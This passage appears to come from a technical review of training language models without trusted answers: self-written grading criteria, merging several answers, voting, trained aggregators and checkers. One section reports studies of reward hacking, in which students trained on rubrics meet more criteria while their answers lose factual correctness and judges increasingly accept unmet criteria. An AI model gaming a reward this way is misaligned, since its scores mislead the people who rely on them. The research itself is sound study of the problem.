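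The student trains with GRPO, which compares each reward with the average for the question, as in TTRL. GRPO already needs several answers per question, so the method mainly adds one merged answer, the list of criteria and the judgements.

### A reward of 0.8

In an example from Jayalath and colleagues, a user asks how to manage mild hypertension. The pseudo-reference recommends dietary changes, exercise and a medical follow-up. The table shows the criteria derived from it and the verdicts on one of the student's answers.

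| Criterion | Met |
| --- | --- |
| Acknowledges the user's symptoms | Yes |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | Yes |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider | Yes |
| Avoids a definitive diagnosis | No |
| Uses an empathetic and appropriate tone | Yes |

The answer meets four of the five criteria, so its reward is 4/5 = 0.8. Whether training reinforces it depends on the other seven answers. If their rewards average 0.6, the average of all eight is 0.625, and this answer is 0.175 above it. Training then makes the whole answer more likely, including the diagnosis it should not have given.

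*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of averaging, because an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. In the hypertension example, a kind tone counts as much as avoiding a premature diagnosis.

### Results for three small models

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Jayalath and colleagues kept 500 for testing and used the rest for training and validation. On MATH-500, they trained on the test problems without the answer key, as in TTRL. In the table, "merged" means the untrained model merged eight of its own answers at inference time.

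| Model | HealthBench: untrained | Merged | Trained | MATH-500: untrained | Merged | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The trained student needs about a ninth of the compute per reply, because it writes one answer while merging at inference time takes nine texts. The trained students also scored higher than the merged answers throughout this table. However, in a second set of measurements in the same paper, merging with Qwen scored 0.44 on HealthBench and 0.86 on MATH-500, slightly above the trained student on both.

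Some of the improvement on HealthBench does not depend on the pool. When the frozen copy wrote its criteria from the question alone, Llama still reached 0.34, so the pseudo-reference accounts for 0.04 of Llama's total gain of 0.09. On MATH-500, Llama reached 0.56 with merged answers and 0.53 with majority labels. Each figure has a standard error of 0.02, so that difference could be due to chance.

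### Criteria, a single verdict or imitation

Jayalath and colleagues also trained students on HealthBench in three other ways. They trained some to imitate the merged answer by ordinary fine-tuning, rewarded others only if a judge considered their whole answer equivalent to the merged one, and trained a third group on the physicians' criteria.

| Training signal | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
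| None | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Imitating the merged answer | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| One verdict on equivalence | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Criteria from the merged answer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Physicians' criteria | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The models' own criteria worked about as well as the physicians' for Qwen and Llama, and better for Gemma. This is surprising, because the test used physicians' criteria. One possible reason is that a small model rarely meets some of the physicians' criteria, and a criterion that all eight answers fail doesn't help rank them. The single verdict was much less reliable, and it left Llama far below its untrained score.

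Imitation barely helped any of the students, and Llama ended at 0.28 with imitation, compared with 0.38 with scoring. However, the two methods differed in more than the type of target. The imitating students trained on answers merged once from the untrained model's pool, while the scored students got a new pseudo-reference at every step as their own answers improved.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation and scoring in speech recognition, using the same fixed targets for both. A teacher model transcribed about 54 hours of customer calls to banks. One student model learned to imitate those transcripts. Another produced four transcripts for each recording and received more reward the closer they were to the teacher's. The table gives the percentage of wrong words.

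| Source of the transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Student that imitated | Student trained on scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper Tiny (weakest teacher) | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Trusted transcripts | – | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Scoring worked much better than imitation when the transcripts contained errors and slightly worse when they were correct. The student trained by imitation copied nearly all of the teacher's wrong words. The student trained by scoring copied 68% of them when a transcript had one error and only 27% when it had eleven or more.

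The difference comes from comparing answers within a group. Suppose the teacher's transcript has a wrong word where all four of the student's attempts have the right one. All four lose the same amount of reward, so subtracting the group's average cancels the loss. Training reinforces the wrong word only if at least one attempt contains it. Before training, the teacher's wrong words appeared in 10–30% of the student's attempts.

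Suppose the pseudo-reference for the Australian question wrongly gives Sydney. If the student writes Canberra in all eight answers, every reward is 0 and the student learns nothing, whereas imitation would have taught it Sydney. But if three of the eight answers are Sydney, scoring reinforces those three.

So scoring offers the most protection when the student doesn't share the teacher's mistakes. In Compute as Teacher, the student probably does share them, because the pseudo-reference comes from its own answers. Teachers from other developers might suit the method better, but Kumar and colleagues used only one teacher at a time and didn't test a merged target.

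Another alternative to scoring by criteria is on-policy distillation from a larger teacher. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that distillation alone scored lower than direct training on criteria on HealthBench and two other datasets, even when the teacher could read the criteria.

### Correct answers that the majority missed

Jayalath and colleagues measured how often merging disagreed with a majority vote on MATH-500, averaged over seven runs.

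| Model | Disagreed with the majority | Right when it disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.4% | 81.5% |

For Qwen, this amounts to about 24 of the 500 problems, of which merging solved about 21. On about five of those (1% of the 500), the merged answer was right although all eight answers in the pool were wrong. On the other 16 or so, merging probably recovered a correct minority answer. Jayalath and colleagues don't report how many correct minority answers it missed, so the share it recovered is unknown.

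Gemma's figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's direct comparison, in which merging with Gemma scored 0.75 and the vote 0.74. A method that disagrees with the vote on 7.4% of problems and is right in 81.5% of those cases should be at least 4.7 points more accurate than the vote. Variation between runs may explain part of the discrepancy. Qwen's lead of four or five points over the vote fits its figures.

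All eight of Gemma's answers were wrong on a problem about a sequence of complex numbers. The sequence starts at 1/137 + i, and each later term is (z + i)/(z − i), where z is the previous term. The task is to find term 2002. The sequence repeats every three terms, so term 2002 equals the first term after the start, 1 + 274i. One of the eight answers set up the right division but failed to cancel the 137, and another made several mistakes at the same point. The merged answer used their method and did the division correctly.

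To check whether the gain came simply from making a ninth attempt, Jayalath and colleagues gave Qwen only one answer to rewrite, which raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.80. With eight answers to merge, accuracy reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote, so the model did use information from several answers.

A pseudo-reference that matches a minority answer strongly affects training. If one of eight answers is right and the pseudo-reference matches it, that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. Training on majority labels would have penalised the right answer. The effect is just as strong if the pseudo-reference matches a wrong minority answer.

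When the merged answer is right but every answer in the pool is wrong, all eight get a reward of 0. None is above the average, so the student learns nothing from that problem in that round. Training the student to imitate the merged answer could still teach it that answer.

### What criteria keep and what they miss

An answer can meet the criterion of suggesting changes to diet and exercise in many ways, such as by recommending "less salt and a walk every day". The update applies to the student's own text, so an unusual wording that meets the criteria can become more likely, which would not happen with imitation.

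This works only if the criteria describe content. Some of the criteria Qwen wrote for HealthBench also specify the answer's format. One criterion for a tuberculosis report requires a diagnostic section with separate subsections for sputum, imaging, blood and other tests, so a report with the same information in a different layout could fail it. Another requires eight pieces of patient information, including occupation and phone number, so leaving out one can lower the score as much as leaving out all eight.

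The criteria can also reward invented facts. In another example, a user asks for hospital admission notes on a man with a stroke and supplies the findings. Qwen's criteria require the notes to state that the patient has had no chest pain, fainting or recent falls, and that he takes a statin. The user mentioned none of this, so notes that stuck to the supplied facts would lose reward.

Valid points that the pseudo-reference leaves out add nothing to the score, so a correct minority point can disappear even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one answer about hypertension advises the user to check whether a painkiller is raising their blood pressure. If the merging model drops this advice, no criterion covers it, and an answer that includes it in place of one of the five listed points loses 0.2. The student can't always include both, because answers longer than 750 tokens get a penalty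 of 1, which Jayalath and colleagues added to discourage padding.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a related weakness in automatically written criteria, which tend to emphasise general qualities such as clarity and neglect the specialised knowledge a task requires. Collecting criteria from several points of view may help. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model write criteria in five roles, including user, educator and subject expert. A student trained on the combined list scored 3.4 points higher on the difficult part of HealthBench than one trained on the best single-role list.

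*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) combined criteria from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, so that one model could supply what the other had missed. A developer with several teachers could similarly derive criteria from each teacher's answer. The combined list would then include the advice about painkillers even if only one teacher gave it. On the capital of Australia, though, the list would contain one criterion for Sydney and another for Canberra, and the developer would still have to choose between them.

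### Meeting more criteria with worse answers

Students can learn to meet more criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with an accurate judge. Three frontier models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they graded by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria.

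On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria are partly responsible. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. Criteria for what an answer should include are easier to write than criteria that cover all the ways it could go wrong.

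Their criteria came from an existing dataset, not a pseudo-reference, so this is only indirect evidence about Compute as Teacher. Its length penalty should also prevent some of the padding. But 76% of the weight in HealthBench's own criteria rewards including something, so a higher HealthBench score may partly reflect more complete answers rather than more accurate ones.

A separate reward for accuracy can reduce the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on criteria alone, the share of answers in which every statement was supported fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. When they added a reward for supported statements and a small one for relevance, the share rose to 27.3%, and the answers still covered more of the required points than before training. Checking support requires a source document or reliable knowledge, which a developer without trusted answers may not have.

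Results also depend on the judge. With Llama as the student, Jayalath and colleagues report a HealthBench score of 0.48 when an 8-billion-parameter Llama checked answers against the criteria during training, and 0.54 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Another 70-billion-parameter Llama graded this test, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones and may favour the larger judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o judged answers in both training and the final test, so any criterion it applies too generously could raise both the reward and the score.

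Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this kind of error changes during training. Among the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met by a student, they calculated the share of verdicts that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A good judge can be cheap. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench with different judges. The student scored 0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B as judge and 0.46 with the much larger Grok 4.20. Judging 1,000 tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with the grading setup they used with Claude Opus 4.6. But when a copy of the student served as the judge, the student scored lower after training than before. It could therefore be risky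 to make Compute as Teacher fully self-contained by replacing GPT-4o as judge with the student's own starting model.

### When the student's answers converge

After training, Jayalath and colleagues merged the student's new answers again, and the result was scarcely better than a single answer. The eight answers to each question had become so similar that there were few differences left to reconcile. GRPO also trains the student only on differences in reward, so a question no longer changes the student once all eight answers meet the same criteria.

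Training on majority labels has a similar limit. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, explain that strong agreement within the pool shrinks the differences between rewards until the updates vanish. Sampling more answers may not help, because He and colleagues found that majority-label training converged and collapsed sooner with 16 or more answers per question. Convergence also removes minority answers that merging might have recovered, such as Canberra when the student writes Sydney all eight times.

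Other researchers have tried to delay the plateau by changing the criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the student compared the student's answers in pairs. On short fiction, a student with a fixed list of criteria levelled off at a 55–65% win rate against the untrained model. The student with added criteria reached about 75% after 1,300 steps, and its output stayed more varied. *RARE* (2026) instead replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, and *EvoRubric* (2026) trains the student to write criteria as well as answers.

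Compute as Teacher already writes new criteria at every training step, but it derives them from the student's latest answers, so the criteria are likely to become more alike as the answers do. A pool of answers from several outside teachers would not narrow this way, and the merged answer might stay ahead of the student for longer. Jayalath and colleagues did not test such a pool. In their experiments, the student wrote all eight answers, and its initial version merged them and wrote the criteria, so the same misconception could affect every stage. The judge is unlikely to correct it, because its prompt includes the criterion and the answer but not the question, and it is instructed to report whether the answer meets the criterion even if the criterion describes something undesirable.

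## Recovering correct minority answers: trained aggregators and checks on disagreement

Voting discards correct answers that a better aggregator could have used. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured this loss on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. They sampled answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and compared ways of reducing eight answers to one. These are the results for AIME 2025.

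| Method | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 35.68 |
| Answer with the highest score from a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.35 |
| Merging by an untrained model | 44.85 |
| Majority vote | 45.89 |
| Merging by AggLM, a model trained to merge | 50.00 |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 61.38 |

Voting scores 15.49 points below pass@8. AggLM scores 4.11 points above voting, which closes 27% of that gap. In the other three competitions, it closes 30% to 57%. These are net figures, because AggLM also solves a few problems for which all eight answers were wrong, and sometimes replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

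Current models do far better on such problems, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods on the same pool. Merging still beats voting when the answers come from a stronger model. When the 1.7-billion-parameter AggLM merged answers from Qwen3-8B, it beat voting by one point on AIME 2025 (79.70 against 78.70) and by more than eight on HMMT 2024 (53.01 against 44.58). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that even untrained merging beat voting with Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger open model. Each of these results used repeated samples from a single model at inference time.

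### Training a model to merge

Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM from Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning. They took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, sampled 128 solutions to each and divided these into 16 sets of eight. Given a problem and one set, AggLM reasons about the solutions and writes its own. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the eight solutions may be correct. The reward is 1 if AggLM's final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

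The choice of training sets made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy if that answer is right. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows the average over the four competitions.

| Easy sets per 100 hard ones | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0 |
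| No training | 41.5 |
| Majority vote, for comparison | 42.4 |

Training AggLM on hard sets alone barely helped and left it slightly worse than a vote. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewards becoming too rare. Such training may also teach the model to distrust popular answers, because the most common answer is wrong in every example. With all the easy sets included, the most common answer is right in 73% of the examples, so a model can earn most of the rewards by choosing it.

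AggLM improved on voting most when the leading answer had few votes, and did about as well as voting when it had many. A developer could therefore save computation by using the vote where agreement is strong and the merging model elsewhere, but this would keep any mistake that nearly all the answers share.

The extra training data doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems directly, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.68% to 37.19%.

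AggLM's reward checks only the final answer, so a student trained to imitate the whole text can learn a bad argument for a correct answer. One problem asks for how many amounts up to 1,000 cents you use the fewest coins by always taking the largest coin that fits, given coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. One of the eight solutions had the right answer, 610, and AggLM chose it. But AggLM's explanation falsely claims that remainders such as 5 cents can be made with fewer coins. The saving actually comes from making 30 cents with three 10-cent coins instead of one 25-cent coin and five 1-cent coins.

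### Pools with one correct answer, or none

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, trained a merging model by ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B wrote several answers to questions with known solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama compared them and wrote a merged answer, with up to about 50 attempts per question. If every answer in the pool was wrong, they told the larger model so and asked it to look for usable steps. They kept only the correct merged answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate these and the comparisons that came with them.

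They tested it on 500 competition problems, with five answers to each from Llama 3 8B. The table shows how many problems each method solved, grouped by how many of the five answers were correct. The reward model had trained on the same problems.

| Correct answers in the pool | Vote | Reward model | Trained merging model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 17 | 36 | 33 |
| 2 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
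| 3 | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 171 | 188 |

The merging model solved 26 more problems than voting. Sixteen of these had one correct answer in the pool, one had two, and nine had none. The reward model was slightly better at finding a lone correct answer, but it got eight problems wrong that voting solved with three correct answers out of five. The merging model recovered nearly as many correct minority answers without those errors.

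Some of the merging model's success may come from solving the problems itself. A version trained on the large model's answers without the written comparisons did slightly better on this pool (37.0% against 36.0%, averaged over three runs). The comparisons helped more on unfamiliar pools, raising average accuracy across pools from seven different models from 57.7% to 62.6%. The version trained with comparisons also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.5% for a single answer to 72.8%, compared with 68.7% for a vote, so a small merging model can be useful with a much stronger teacher.

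### Checking the point of disagreement

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a method that compares solutions only where they diverge. A program splits each solution into steps and joins steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree. At each fork, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. The method returns one of the existing answers.

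In one example, six friends eat 36 slices of cheese pizza and 24 of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need 3 + 3 = 6 pizzas. One model added all the slices together before converting to pizzas, and another counted a seventh person. A reader who sees the competing steps side by side can spot both mistakes without solving the whole problem again.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditing model with DPO on questions with known answers, preferring the branch that led to the right answer. They then tested it on two sets of school mathematics questions, one where the majority was right and one where only a minority was. The auditor kept 97.28% of the correct majority answers and recovered 65.35% of the correct minority answers. A model that solved each problem from scratch scored 76.87% and 34.65% on the same two sets.

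Those percentages fit groups of 147 and 101 questions. The scores of 89.60% and 6.70% for an ordinary judge model don't correspond to a whole number of questions in either group, so they may contain errors. The same comparison on AMC competition problems appears to use only 12 and 11 questions, and one of its scores, 3.64%, is impossible with 11.

In a later, larger experiment that is closer to the free-text problem, three agents gave short answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and to questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts from a text. An answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted form of the right answer. In the table, "recovered" means an aggregator replaced a wrong vote with a correct answer, and "lost" means the reverse. These counts are calculated from the percentages Yang and colleagues report.

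| Aggregator | MuSiQue: accuracy (%) | Recovered | Lost | TriviaQA: accuracy (%) | Recovered | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | 29.8 | – | – | 59.9 | – | – |
| Judge reading full solutions | 30.5 | 147 | 131 | 58.5 | 152 | 192 |
| Untrained auditor | 32.3 | 124 | 63 | 60.9 | 105 | 73 |
| Trained auditor | 34.2 | 186 | 80 | 63.4 | 137 | 32 |

On TriviaQA, the judge recovered more correct minority answers than the trained auditor, but it overturned so many correct majorities that it did worse than a vote. No selector could have fixed most of the vote's errors, because none of the three answers was correct in 83% of them on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

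### The cost of overturning a correct majority

An aggregator that overturns a vote gains a correct answer with probability p and loses one with probability at most 1 − p. When one of the two answers must be right, overturning helps only if p is above one half. This is hard to achieve because minority answers are usually wrong.

*Minority Sentinel* (He et al.) measured how often majority voting discards a correct answer, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175.

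| Rule for overturning the vote | Correctly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy over all 1,754 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The paper counts the majority as right in every split where the minority was wrong. If both were wrong on some questions, the true losses would be smaller.

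Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that predicts whether the minority is correct, without answering the question itself. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplies some of the features by grading the arguments. The classifier was trained on questions with known answers on which the models disagreed.

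Its caution left 136 of the 175 correct minority answers unrecovered. It worked best on school mathematics, where it recovered 11 of 16 without a mistake. On CommonsenseQA, it recovered three of 54 and wrongly overturned two. Models can point out a specific error in arithmetic, which is harder to do for common-sense questions that may have several plausible answers.

The overall gain is probably somewhat overestimated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same labelled questions on which they report the result. With one threshold for all six datasets, also chosen on those questions, the gain was 1.08 points.

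If the evidence against the majority answer is suggestive but weak, a developer preparing training data can leave the question out, which a system answering a user often can't do. Omitting one training example is usually better than training the student model on a wrong answer.

### Weights and inverse surprising popularity

Patterns of agreement across many questions can also identify a minority worth trusting, without anyone reading the reasoning. The optimal weights of Ai and colleagues, which an earlier section gave for two options, extend to K options. A model with accuracy x has the weight

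log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

Suppose the Australian question from Pool 2 has four options. Models A, B and D answer Sydney and are generally right 50% of the time, while models C and E answer Canberra and are generally right 80% of the time. Each Sydney vote then has a weight of log 3 = 1.10, and each Canberra vote has a weight of log 12 = 2.48, so Canberra wins by 4.97 to 3.30.

Without an answer key, the accuracies have to come from how often the models agree. Take two options per question and models whose errors are independent. For models i and j, let c be twice their rate of agreement minus one, so that c is 0 at chance and 1 if they always agree. Then

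c = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1).

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve model 1 and dividing by the third gives (2x₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Ai and colleagues use the same principle but fit all pairs of models at once.

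The calculation fails if models share mistakes. If models 2 and 3 have the same accuracies as before but share enough errors to agree on 80% of questions, the estimated accuracies become 75% for model 1, 97% for model 2 and 82% for model 3. Model 1, the best of the three, now appears to be the worst, and a vote weighted by these estimates would favour the two models that make the same mistakes.

Inverse surprising popularity uses agreement more directly. It adapts a rule for human crowds that picks the answer that gets more votes than the crowd predicted. Ai and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the original rule favours the right answer by a smaller expected margin than a plain vote. Their inverse version predicts each answer's votes as if every other model had given a different answer from its actual one, then subtracts that prediction from the real count. With two options,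 this is equivalent to a vote in which each model's weight is 1 plus its average c with the others.

In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess at random. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The reliable models always agree with each other and match the guessers only by chance, so each gets a weight of 1 + (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.33, while each guesser gets a weight of 1. The right answer wins every tie, which raises accuracy from 87.5% to 100%.

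Overturning a clear majority is harder. If C and E were always right in a two-option version of Pool 2, and A, B and D were guessing, C and E would each have a weight of 1.25. Their answer, Canberra, would then lose 2.5 to 3. Canberra would win under the optimal weights, which give a highly accurate model much more influence.

With four models from different developers, the estimated weights raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.32% to 90.37%, and inverse surprising popularity raised it to 90.01%. On harder questions, where at least two models chose the same wrong option, voting scored 17.23%, inverse surprising popularity 18.66% and the estimated weights 24.79%. So the weights recovered some correct minority answers, but most of the errors remained.

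Both methods assume that every question has the same number of options, that no model does worse than chance and that errors are independent given the right answer. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to some cases with dependent errors, and their experiments do not require perfect independence. Neither method helps with repeated samples from one model, because they all get the same weight. Both methods also give each model a single weight for the whole dataset, although a model can be strong in geography and weak in law.

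### What carries over to free text

Short factual answers are the easiest to handle because a program can group them by meaning and treat each group as an option. The number of options would then differ between questions, which breaks an assumption behind the weights. Ai and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. For longer answers, a developer could weight individual claims, but would first have to decide which ones contradict each other.

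A trained aggregator can work without fixed answer options, but training it requires questions with known answers. For example, a program determines AggLM's reward by comparing its final answer with the correct one. A developer could train an aggregator on mathematics and then apply it to questions without an answer key, but Zhao and colleagues tested AggLM only on mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues tested their merging model on longer answers using FeTaQA, which asks for full-sentence answers to questions about tables and was not in the model's training data. Its average score on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, was 86.0, compared with 84.3 for universal self-consistency and 82.8 for a single answer. These scores indicate that merging can work on sentences, but word overlap is weak evidence of whether the model recovered facts that only a minority of answers had right.

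A correct minority answer is also easier to recognise if the answers or the question contain evidence. The wrong solutions to the pizza problem contain visible mistakes, and each MuSiQue question comes with a text to check answers against. For the Australian question, an auditor sees only answers without any reasoning, and so has no evidence to compare.

### Training students on recovered answers

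*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a student on recovered minority answers. Shen and colleagues trained a checking model on mathematics problems with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities. The checker takes a problem and a solution and scores the solution from 0 to 9. The researchers then froze the checker and used it to set rewards while training a student on different problems without an answer key.

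For each problem, the checker first examines the student's most common answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. If it is lower, the checker applies the same rule to the second most common answer. If neither passes, every reward is 0 and the problem has no direct effect on that update.

Suppose 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are correct, and four give other wrong answers. Majority labels would reward the 18. If the checker rejects their answer and accepts the second most common one, the 10 correct samples earn the reward instead, and their answer may become the majority in later rounds.

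TRUER improved on majority labels in all nine combinations of student, checker and test. On about 40 AMC problems, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.09% with majority labels, 57.11% with a checker of its own size and 59.38% with a larger checker. The larger checker closed 38.5% of the gap between training on majority labels and training on known answers. Shen and colleagues tested the students on the same problems they had trained on, so these scores don't show how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

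In one comparison, training the checker cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52.11% to 18.35%. Even a trained checker can't help if it keeps rejecting both answers, or if the correct answer is only the third most common.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks solutions with code, whereas TRUER uses a trained checker. A solution that passes a calculation check counts as several votes. For example, a right answer with two verified votes beats a wrong answer with five unverified votes and becomes the label if each verified vote counts for more than 2.5. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20.8%, from 15.8% with majority labels. On MATH-500, the rise from 73.0% to 74.6% was smaller than the variation between runs.

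Both methods need the right answer to remain in the student's samples, so a check that begins after the student has stopped producing it is too late. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating a wrong label as a fixed fault and ignoring how the damage develops during training.

In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students on correct solutions from discussions in which three teachers, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, had debated reasoning questions over several rounds. A correct solution from one teacher could therefore become a target even if the other two disagreed. However, they used an answer key to identify the correct solutions, so their method doesn't solve the problem of finding them without one.

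Zhou and colleagues also found that a student may fail to learn an answer that is in its training data. After the first round of training, the students still missed some questions for which the discussions contained correct solutions. They then had each student write new lessons from the discussions, including lessons on the questions it had missed, and train on those that passed a check. This raised a Mistral student's average accuracy on four tests from 69.41% to 74.29%.

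None of these studies trained a student on correct minority answers that were recovered from several different models without an answer key or a calculation check. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work train the original model on AggLM's merged solutions. A developer with trusted answers to some questions could train a checker on those questions and use it to choose among several teachers' answers to the rest.

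## What happens to unusual but valid phrasings

In Pool 1 of the Australian example, a vote on exact strings chose Sydney, although three of the five models answered Canberra, because their different wordings split the vote. Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) with word overlap gave its lowest score to "Parliament sits in Canberra", so an unusual wording like this may never become the target. A student that learns one standard wording for each question may lose the ability to vary its language.

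Only split support makes the target wrong. Otherwise the target is correct but covers fewer phrasings than the pool of answers, and whether that matters depends on what the student model is for.

### Valid wordings that score as errors

Ben-David, Keller and colleagues (2020) found in *Semantically Driven Sentence Fusion* that exact matching counts equivalent answers as different even in a simple task, joining two sentences with a connective such as "however" or "because". The usual test accepted an output only if it matched a single reference word for word. They read 50 outputs marked wrong from each of two datasets and found that 40% and 44% were valid variants. They also had five people compare each of 350 reference texts with a version that used a different connective of the same kind. The majority rated the two equally good in 74.6% of cases, preferred the new version in 9.4% and preferred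 the original in 7.1%.

Similarity scores give partial credit, but they can still rank a valid wording below a wrong one. In one example, the water in some wells has risen and, "as a result", farm work is going on. BERTScore gave 0.9713 to a version with "hence", which keeps the meaning, and 0.9745 to a version with "however", which changes it. An aggregator that relied on this score would choose the wrong version. Ben-David and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

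### How alike different models' answers are

Selection can preserve only the wordings in the pool, and several models may supply fewer different wordings than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a metaphor. They compared the answers' embeddings with a similarity score that is close to 1 for very similar texts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

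Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Answers to one request share a topic, a style and often a length, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70–0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments, so the models do repeat ideas.

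Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
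| --- | --- | --- |
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The most common alternative | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups, rivers and weavers, but the labels show one dominant idea, the river, and many rare ones. If a developer drew five answers independently from these collections, all five would include a river about 34% of the time with the newer models and 60% with the older ones. A small pool of answers therefore often leaves out the rare ideas.

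### Variety of wording and variety of ideas

A common way to measure variety is the effective number of types,

exp(−Σ p log p), summed over the types,

where p is each type's share of the total. Three equally common types give a value of 3. For Pool 1, the value is 3.8 if each distinct string is a type and 2.0 if each distinct meaning is. Neither number isolates the variety at stake here, which is the three wordings of one correct answer. To measure that, a developer has to fix the content first and then compare the wordings within it.

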